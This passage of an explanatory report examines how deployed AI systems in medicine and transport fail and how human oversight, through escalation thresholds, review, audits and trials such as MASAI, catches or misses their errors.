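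The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble future use. Three thousand trips down the same street in one dry week provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 varied ones. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the failure-free trials tested the old version. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects.

### The Epic sepsis model

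A system can end up being used outside the conditions it was built for without anyone noticing. This happened with a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, built the tool using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals then adopted it.

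Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their institution in 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened and found an AUC of 0.63, as described in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

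At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases.

The problem came from Epic's definition of sepsis as well as from differences between patients. Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, given the definition it used.

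A later Michigan study found that the older model worked best once doctors already suspected sepsis, when a warning was least useful. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model was 87% accurate when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

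The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the patients. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external studies.

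A hospital could not have detected this from the software's behaviour. The model gave a score whether or not a patient resembled those in its training data, and a missed case looked like any other case of sepsis that staff had found late. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the tool needed no review by the Food and Drug Administration and that no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

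Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when the company developed the first model. Hospitals can also tune the new version on their own past records, so that the data behind the model more closely matches their patients.

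*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

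The new model still behaved very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many of its own cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with thresholds set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the new model saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model.

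### When a model stays the same and its inputs change

A model validated on a hospital's own patients can still lose accuracy later. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their alert thresholds or their intended use during that time. System A predicted which patients would need intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome.

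The study measured calibration as well as AUC. A model is well calibrated if about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC before deployment | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before deployment | First six months | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
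| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUC hardly changed in the first six months, but calibration was already getting worse. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks were less accurate. If system A's later slope and intercept are read as one fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%. Such errors matter because staff act when a predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold.

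Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patient population, which were only weakly related to it. In A and B, the gaps were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed. Counting missing fields is an easy way for a hospital to get an early warning, because it can do this as soon as the model runs, but it may wait 3 to 14 days to learn whether a patient had sepsis and up to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

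The study shows associations at one organization, and part of the decline may have another explanation. If a ward team acts on a warning and keeps a patient out of intensive care, the records show a high predicted risk and no bad outcome, so a useful model looks overconfident. Calibration fell most in systems A and B, whose scores fed directly into alerts or escalation lists. This effect explains less about system D, which gave radiologists a risk estimate and had the largest fall in AUC.

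Model performance often declines over time, but not inevitably. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields, but warns against treating that figure as a forecast for medical tools. It recommends setting thresholds in advance for investigating or suspending a model, and planning how to return to an earlier version. Few hospitals are probably doing this thoroughly, since *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

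### The cost of tight limits

The main drawback of a constraint is that the system does less useful work. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available, because early scores without one vary too much. Wong and colleagues found that this rule excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the figure was 30%, those patients had no reliable prediction before sepsis began. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 exclude these patients, and accuracy figures for a constrained system are of little use without the share of cases they cover.

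Whether to exclude a group of cases depends on the stakes. If nobody checks the output and a declined case costs nothing extra, handling a case is worthwhile when

**(1 − error rate) × value of a correct result > error rate × failure cost**

Suppose a correct result is worth $10. Outside the constrained context, where the system is wrong 20% of the time, it should be used only if an error costs less than $40, or four times the value of a correct result. Inside the context, where it is wrong 0.1% of the time, an error can cost almost $10,000, or 999 times that value. A shop that recommends films can therefore leave its system nearly unconstrained, but a hospital, where errors can cost far more, must limit the cases its system handles.

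Companies have a strong incentive to widen the limits anyway. Most of the spending on a model comes before its first use, so each extra city, hospital or type of customer brings in revenue at little added cost. A driverless-taxi company, for instance, earns nothing outside its service area. MITRE describes "pixie dusters", people who want to apply AI as widely as possible and to reuse a successful model on a new problem without the right data, equipment or training. Errors in the new setting may also harm other people rather than the company.

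Enveloping has a different drawback. Floridi warned that a technology may work well, or at all, only if the people who share its surroundings change their habits to suit it. A warehouse can ban pedestrians from its robots' aisles with little inconvenience to anyone, but a city that banned them from streets used by driverless cars would be taking those streets away from its residents.

Widening the limits can be reasonable when a model has improved, but the old safety record is weak evidence of safety under the new conditions. Even a million clean daytime trips don't test how the car drives at night. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 3,000 clean night trips just to show a failure rate below 0.1%, and somebody would have to supervise the car during those trips. Adding one new condition at a time also makes it easier to identify the cause if errors rise.

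## How human review catches errors, and what it costs

A person supervising a self-driving car may have a second or two to prevent a crash. A clerk who checks an AI system's invoices before the company pays them could spend ten minutes on each one. Both provide human oversight, but the clerk is much more likely to stop an error in time.

### Four ways to oversee a system

Suppose a company uses AI to process 1,000 supplier invoices a day. A clerk could approve every payment, decide only the cases the system escalates, watch the payments go out and stop any that look wrong, or audit the payments afterwards.

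| Arrangement | Time for each decision | Can the clerk still prevent the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves every output | As long as the company allows, because the payment waits | Yes |
| Handles escalated cases | The same, but for far fewer cases | Yes for those cases, no for the rest |
| Watches and can intervene | Seconds or minutes, until the payment clears | Only by noticing and acting in time |
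| Audits afterwards | Days or weeks | No, but the clerk may recover the money and prevent a repeat |

Approval seems the safest, since no payment goes out until somebody agrees to it, but the time available for each decision depends on staffing. At two minutes per invoice, 1,000 invoices take more than 33 hours, a day's work for just over four clerks. If the company employs only two, they have less than a minute per invoice to finish in a day, and they will probably approve some without reading them properly.

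Someone who watches a system has even less control over the time available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that such a person may have. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises that the system is doing something wrong and decides whether to override it. An alarm can prompt a handover, but the person must already understand the situation to take control safely. Error detection is often harder because nothing prompts it, and a wrong payment may look routine.

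An audit comes too late to correct the cases it examines, but it can find problems that are invisible in any single case. For example, a reviewer who sees one rejected loan application at a time could easily miss that the system rejects one group more often than another. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It involves studying results over days or weeks, then retraining the system or changing how staff use it. They recommend combining it with real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm.

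### Escalation

Escalation is a compromise between approving everything and approving nothing. It usually works like this:

1. The system completes a case and gives its answer a confidence score, such as 85%.
2. Software compares the score with a threshold, which the company has chosen by testing the system on cases with known answers.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the company uses the answer without review.
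4. If the score is lower, a person takes the case and decides it.

The score can come from the model's own statement of how sure it is, from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Asking again uses more computing, so getting a better score may too.

A system's confidence scores can be good or bad in two ways. They have good calibration if they match how often its answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. They have good discrimination if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

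Escalation depends mainly on discrimination. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 95%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which answers to escalate because they are all the same. Suppose another system gives every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98%. It is poorly calibrated, since none of the answers with 98% confidence are right, but a threshold of 98.5% would send every error to a person and nothing else. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, a threshold only needs scores that rank cases in a useful order.

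Calibration matters when someone treats a confidence score as a probability. Suppose an uncaught error costs $500, a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Review then pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 5%, so a company might send every answer with less than 95% confidence to a person. That threshold is right only if answers with 95% confidence are wrong about 5% of the time.

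A change in calibration can also make a threshold that the company chose by testing less effective. If a new version of the model assigns higher confidence to every case, fewer cases fall below the old threshold and more errors go unreviewed, even if the cases rank in the same order of confidence. The company has to test the threshold again after each update.

### A worked example

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. People review the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 35 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those catches 28 and misses 7. The other 15 errors are among the 800 cases that nobody reviewed, so 22 errors remain. If the reviewer catches only 40%, or 14 errors, 36 remain.

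The overall catch rate is the share of errors that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. It is 56% (70% × 80%) with the better reviewer and 28% (70% × 40%) with the worse one. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the 15 errors that never reach review.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Reviewer catches | Errors left | Reviews per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
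| 200 least confident | 35 | 80% | 22 | 7 |
| 200 least confident | 35 | 40% | 36 | 14 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 80% | 42 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 25 |

Choosing cases by confidence gives the reviewer 3.5 times as many errors to find as choosing them at random. Reviewing the remaining 800 cases would catch only 12 more errors, or one for every 67 reviews. At $2 per review, the first 28 errors cost about $14 each to catch, and the last 12 cost about $133 each. Whether those 12 are worth catching depends on how much an uncaught error costs.

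Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. The system got 165 of the 200 reviewed cases right. If the reviewer gets 5% of those wrong, that adds about 8 errors, for a total of 30 with the better reviewer and 44 with the worse one. The worse reviewer would then have checked 200 cases to reduce errors from 50 to 44.

The company can't see the 15 errors in the cases it accepted unless it audits some of them. A random sample of 100 accepted cases would contain about two errors on average, but there is a 13% chance it would contain none. Companies that use escalation therefore need fairly large audits to find out which errors it misses.

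### READY: the same accuracy, different amounts of review

The READY study (Chatrath et al., September 2026) tested how well this works with real AI agents. Each of the 16 agents stated its confidence in every verdict as a percentage. The researchers used half of the 750 patient-record audits to choose a threshold for each agent and the other half to test it.

The agents' confidence was only moderately informative. The researchers used the AUC, this time to measure how well the confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The worked example above assumes more informative scores, since its split of the errors implies an AUC of at least about 0.76 if the scores are no worse than random within each group.

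More accurate agents did not have more informative confidence scores. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUC of the sixteen agents but one of the lowest accuracies, at 66.4%. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.60 and Sonnet 5 had one of 0.68. Clinicians would therefore have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 to meet the 76% target, about a third more than the 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

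An agent passed only if the test results gave 95% confidence that it and its reviewers would together get at least 76% of cases right. The best estimates of this combined accuracy were 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. They imply that about 78% of the verdicts accepted from GPT-5.4 and about 84% of those accepted from Sonnet 5 were right.

Nobody measured the reviewers, however. The study assumed that 90% of escalated cases would end with the right verdict, and no clinician actually reviewed them for the experiment. The researchers repeated the calculation with other assumptions and chose new thresholds each time:

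| Assumed share of escalated cases decided correctly | Review needed with GPT-5.4 | Review needed with Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The difference between the two agents almost disappears when reviewers are perfect, but grows to 27 percentage points when reviewers are right 80% of the time. At that 80% level, nine of the sixteen agents could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Reviewers' accuracy also limits overall accuracy. If they get 90% of escalated cases right and the accepted verdicts are less accurate than that, no escalation threshold can bring overall accuracy above 90%.

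The assumption may be too generous, because the agent escalates difficult cases. A record with missing laboratory results is hard for an agent to judge and may be just as hard for a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success could depend on which cases they receive, but their main calculation uses the same 90% throughout. Before relying on these figures, a hospital would have to measure how often its own reviewers succeed on the cases its agent escalates.

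The exact amount of review an agent needs also depends on how finely it grades its confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different scores, none of which gave a workable threshold, so it met the accuracy target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had more informative scores, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its available threshold made the combined decisions of agent and reviewer much more accurate than the target required. The researchers therefore advise comparing agents over a range of targets. The general finding that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review is more secure than the ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

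GLM-5.2 shows why it is risky to trust a threshold that has only just worked. It needed the least review, 10.9%, and its estimated result was 76.2%. But the test was too small to rule out a true result as low as 72.5%, so GLM-5.2 failed.

### MASAI: a trial with real reviewers

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), measured what happens when radiologists and AI work together in routine breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. MASAI tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that most needed a second reading.

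Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist made every final decision.

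This combines approval and escalation. A person looked at every image, so the AI never cleared anyone by itself, but it determined how much human attention each image received.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Each of the 16 radiologists rolled a die before every session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI-supported group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued.

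Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results on workload and detection in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

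| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour, at which this would save about 970 hours. Nobody timed the work, and the difficult mammograms that still got two readings may take longer than average. The saving also has to cover the price of the AI system, and the researchers had not finished analysing cost-effectiveness when they reported the detection results.

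AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with only seven more false alarms. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, and treating them does harm. But 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The trial also found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the non-invasive type least likely to become dangerous.

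Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that radiologists missed. The aim was to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more of them. It led to 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim, though narrowly, and the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the evidence. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant but still describes a future for AI-supported reading.

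Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have made the groups nearly identical. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference may be chance, but many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and a few perhaps never. Results from later screening rounds would help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

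### Why the workflow may have succeeded

The most likely reason the workload fell without a loss of detection is that the AI's risk scores were very informative. At the safety check, the 7% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or 85%. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 of these mammograms, compared with about one for every 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7, so a second reading is far more useful in the high-risk group. These figures somewhat overstate how well the scores predicted cancer, because the radiologists knew the scores and the count leaves out any cancers they missed.

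Better use of the second reader can explain why detection didn't fall, but not easily why it rose, since two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group, including those the AI would have scored as 10. The increase probably came from the AI's marks, which may have drawn the radiologists' attention to small tumours they would otherwise have overlooked.

The risk scores may also have changed how the radiologists judged the images. The researchers deliberately used this effect, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", expecting radiologists to be slower to dismiss a faint abnormality on a mammogram scored as high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on one scored as low-risk. The radiologists did not simply follow the AI, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk category. Reading the image before turning on the marks may have helped them form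 their own view.

Other studies have initially withheld the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI acted as an independent third reader. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the radiologists' first reading independent, but it doesn't help them see more during that reading.

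Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which other ways of adding AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading without it. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may be due to its workflow, but note that it also used different software. In a Spanish study that kept double reading and gave the radiologists AI support, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women. This fits the idea that seeing the AI's results helps, but the comparison was with women screened earlier, and the workload did not fall.

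The radiologists may also have learned with practice when to trust the AI, as Hernström and colleagues suggest. The AI-supported group had found 20% more cancers than the comparison group at the safety check and 29% more by the end. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI-supported group and 59 in the comparison group among roughly the last 26,000 women, a difference of nearly 60%. These numbers are small enough that the change could be due to chance.

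MASAI tested the whole workflow at once, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. That would take further groups, such as one with two readers and AI marks, or one with risk scores but no marks. No group used AI alone, so the trial also doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. But they clearly prevented many unnecessary recalls. At the safety check, recalling everyone in the highest-risk category would have added 301 recalls to the 861 the radiologists made.

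Other clinics may not get the same results. In MASAI, one centre did all the reading, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone, so the trial did not test single readings by less experienced staff.

Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. Lång and colleagues found no sign of harmful automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because false alarms did not increase. This is reassuring about unnecessary recalls, but automation bias could also lead a radiologist to pass a low-risk image too quickly, and a cancer missed this way would appear later as an interval cancer. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI if studies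 keep finding it safe.

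## Why human supervisors miss errors

Most of the radiologists in the MASAI trial had years of experience, and they all saw the same images as the AI. Many supervisors of AI systems are in a weaker position. They may trust the AI too much, lose concentration, see errors too rarely to expect them, lack time or information, or have forgotten how to do the task themselves. Each problem needs a different remedy.

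### How errors get past a person

Someone with automation bias accepts a machine's wrong answer even though they can see the evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 80% when it was right.

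Agreeing with an AI system may also look less risky to a supervisor than overruling it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that an expert who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

Loss of attention is a different problem, because the supervisor never examines the error. It mostly affects people who watch a system that seldom requires intervention. Gaube and colleagues say that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring because they can't stay vigilant.

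Even attentive people miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

A supervisor may also lack the information they need to recognise an error. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant signs may be hidden, arrive late or be scattered across several systems. A clerk who sees an invoice but no delivery record can't tell that the goods never arrived, even with an hour to check. Employers can make this worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Anyone who approves an AI agent's actions one after another faces the same pressure.

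### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to produce these problems together. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than running a plant normally, because something has usually gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice, and must work out what the plant is doing before acting. Bainbridge also cited research on vigilance suggesting that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest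 investment in training.

Another of her ironies applies especially well to AI. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly equipped to check those decisions and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Better systems, worse supervision

A more accurate system leaves its supervisor fewer errors to find. A supervisor who checks 200 cases a day will encounter ten errors a day if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If the supervisor becomes less careful or less practised as a result, they will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

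The catch rates in this table are invented, but they show what can happen over 10,000 cases:

| System | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Reviews per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5% | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| Slightly better model | 3% | 60% | 120 | 56 |
| Much better model | 0.5% | 40% | 30 | 500 |
| Much better model, no reviewer | 0.5% | 0% | 50 | – |

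More errors get through with the slightly better model than with the original, because the reviewer's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the model's error rate fell. This can't happen if the model improves enough. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses 20%, so their miss rate can rise fivefold at most. A model that makes less than a fifth as many errors is therefore an improvement even if the reviewer stops catching anything. The better the reviewer was originally, the more the model has to improve to guarantee this. If the reviewer caught 95% of errors, the model would have to make less than a twentieth as many.

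At $2 per review, the cost of catching an error also rises, from $50 with the original model to $1,000 with the much better one.

### What 106 experiments found

If people supervised AI well, a person and an AI system together should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

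They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
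| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers of AI output do. They may have done better than either alone in tasks such as writing text or making images, but only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from such tasks, and the average gain could be due to chance. The difference in results between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

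The last two rows fit Bainbridge's point about checking a better decision-maker. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

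For every 100 birds, the AI alone made 27 errors, while people and the AI together made 10. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. If they corrected ten of the AI's 27 errors, for example, they must have changed 14 correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

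Whether the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis published in September 2026, offers a reason. It covered all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with gains in experiments that gave this feedback and with losses in those that didn't. That makes sense, because people who never learn the outcome can't tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. But the reanalysis compared experiments that already differed in whether they gave feedback, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

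The meta-analysis doesn't show that human review is useless. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many tested crowdworkers or students on tasks unlike their normal work. The comparison is also demanding, since a company may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but a reviewer may be worth having to catch a few very expensive ones. The AI systems studied date from 2023 or earlier. Today's are much more accurate, so human involvement probably lowers performance on more tasks.

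### Do doctors lose their skill?

Researchers are now asking whether Bainbridge's worry about lost practice applies to colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

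The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

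However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could explain the fall, because the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was more likely.

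Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as happens when an unusually good period ends by chance. They also acknowledge that the number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, even though AI had raised detection by an average of 8 points in 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them get used to AI and then do worse without it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain these numbers just as well, since either would lower detection both with and without AI.

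A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
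| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

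Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. People may rely on AI while they have it and recover once it's gone. The Polish case is more relevant to supervising AI, because a supervisor has to step in during a period when the machine normally does the work.

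Evidence of lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

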